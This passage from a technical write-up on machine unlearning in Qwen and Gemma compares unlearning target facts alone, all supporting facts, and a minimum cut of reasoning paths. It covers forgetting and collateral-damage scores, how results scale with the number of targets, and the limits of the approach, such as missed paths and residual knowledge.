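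Unlearning a fact that several reasoning paths share is often the way to block those paths while removing the least knowledge. The resulting set of unlearned facts resembles one of Wu and colleagues' minimal deep unlearning sets, but it blocks only the paths in the graph that the search has built.

### Forgetting and damage in three settings

The researchers compared unlearning the targets alone (100 facts on Qwen), the targets with every supporting fact the search had found (616), and the targets with the minimum cut (236). They used gradient ascent and NPO, each with and without retain training, as well as SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison.

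The forgetting score uses supporting paths from a separate graph that the researchers built from the text of the novels. A path is only as strong as its weakest fact, so its confidence $c$ is the lowest confidence among its facts. If the unlearned model gets any of these facts wrong, the path scores 1. Otherwise it scores

$$1-\frac{c_{after}}{c_{before}}$$

For example, a path whose weakest fact drops from 0.70 to 0.35 scores 0.5. The table averages the five methods' results, and all five methods updated every weight. The column for neighbouring facts gives the share of answers that stayed the same, excluding the targets and their supporting facts.

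| Model and setting | Forgetting | Neighbouring facts | General knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before | 0 | 1 | 0.818 | 0.900 |
| Qwen, targets only | 0.759 | 0.890 | 0.815 | 0.892 |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 0.952 | 0.672 | 0.812 | 0.879 |
| Qwen, minimum cut | 0.915 | 0.795 | 0.814 | 0.888 |
| Gemma, before | 0 | 1 | 0.760 | 0.814 |
| Gemma, targets only | 0.407 | 0.917 | 0.752 | 0.759 |
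| Gemma, all supporting facts | 0.803 | 0.385 | 0.740 | 0.295 |
| Gemma, minimum cut | 0.630 | 0.900 | 0.749 | 0.696 |

On Qwen, the cut achieved most of the forgetting that removing all supporting facts did, with less damage to neighbouring facts. NPO with retain training gave the best compromise. Its forgetting score rose from 0.555 with the targets alone to 0.883 with the cut, while the share of unchanged neighbouring answers fell only from 0.948 to 0.891.

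The averages for Gemma don't show that the model collapsed in several cases. When gradient ascent or NPO removed all the supporting facts without retain training, the forgetting score was a perfect 1.000, but the scores for neighbouring facts and reasoning were both zero. A path counts as blocked whenever the model answers one of its questions wrongly, so a model that can no longer answer any questions also scores 1.000. The general-knowledge score changed little, probably because the researchers scored that test by ranking the options by probability, whereas the reasoning test required written answers.

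SimNPO allows a fairer comparison on Gemma because the model kept working in all three settings. With the targets alone, forgetting was 0.419 and the share of neighbouring answers left unchanged was 0.898. These figures were 0.687 and 0.905 with the cut, and 0.809 and 0.790 with all supporting facts. The cut did no extra damage to neighbouring facts here, though reasoning fell from 0.788 to 0.738.

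Unlearning the targets alone weakened most of Qwen's supporting paths, possibly because the targets involve the same small set of characters and may support one another. If Ron's relation to Ginny and Ginny's relation to her father are both targets, removing the second also blocks a path to the first. A developer asked to unlearn a single fact would not get this benefit.

Some of the gain from the cut came from more training. When the researchers enlarged the targets-only set for Qwen to 236 examples, the same number as for the cut, its average forgetting score rose from 0.759 to 0.844. Choosing the right supporting facts added the remaining 0.071, to reach 0.915, but lowered the share of unchanged neighbouring answers by the same amount, from 0.866 to 0.795.

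The training method also mattered. With LoRA, unlearning Qwen's targets alone gave negative forgetting scores for three of the five unlearning methods, meaning the model became more confident in the supporting paths. The cut improved all five scores, but they still ranged from −0.051 to 0.789. Gradient ascent had the highest score and lowered the reasoning score from 0.900 to 0.622.

### What a developer has to give up

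The facts in the cut are all true, and nobody has asked for most of them to be removed. On Qwen, the cut added 136 such facts to the 100 targets. The score for neighbouring facts excludes them, so their loss is in addition to the fifth of neighbouring answers that changed. In the worked example, a reader who asks who Ginny's parents are would no longer get an answer, although only her relation to Ron was supposed to be secret. Whether this loss is acceptable depends on whether the developer ought to block deductions at all, and standards for unlearning differ on that.

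Removing more facts doesn't guarantee that the target is safe, because the search can miss paths. Ron and Ginny also have a brother called Percy. If the model still contains the facts that he is a brother of both, and the search missed them, it still follows that Ron and Ginny are siblings. For 7% of Gemma's targets, the search found no valid path, so DUMIC could remove only the target, although the graph built from the novels contained supporting paths for all of them. Across all targets, the search found 1,376 valid paths on Gemma, while a search of that graph found 2,794.

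Forgetting weakens as the number of targets grows. Averaged over the five methods on Qwen, the forgetting score was 0.991 for 50 targets, 0.915 for 100 and 0.729 for 200. With SimNPO, it fell from 0.996 to 0.485. The researchers suggest that the search covered the additional targets less well, which would leave more paths open. A company that handles thousands of erasure requests would be far outside the tested range.

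Some routes don't pass through the graph, such as a guess from the surname Ron and Ginny share, or a removed fact that the user already knows.

The test may miss leakage through chained questions because it checks each supporting fact with a direct multiple-choice question and never requires the model to combine facts. If unlearning has only suppressed the answer to "Who is Ginny's father?", a chained question could still recover that fact, just as it can recover a target. DUMIC reduces the number of facts from which someone can deduce the target, but it relies on the same unlearning methods that leave residual knowledge behind.

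The model's confidence in a fact also doesn't show how much the fact matters to anyone. Models tend to be most confident about facts that many texts repeat, so the cut will remove an obscure fact before a famous one, even if the obscure fact is the name of the only specialist who treats a rare disease and the famous one is a film star's birthday.

A developer could protect the two facts about who Ginny's parents are by giving them an infinite cost. The minimum cut would then remove the facts about Ron's parents instead, at a cost of 1.87. But someone would have to decide which facts to protect for every target and everyone connected with it. If every fact on a path needs protection, no cut can block the deduction without removing one of them.
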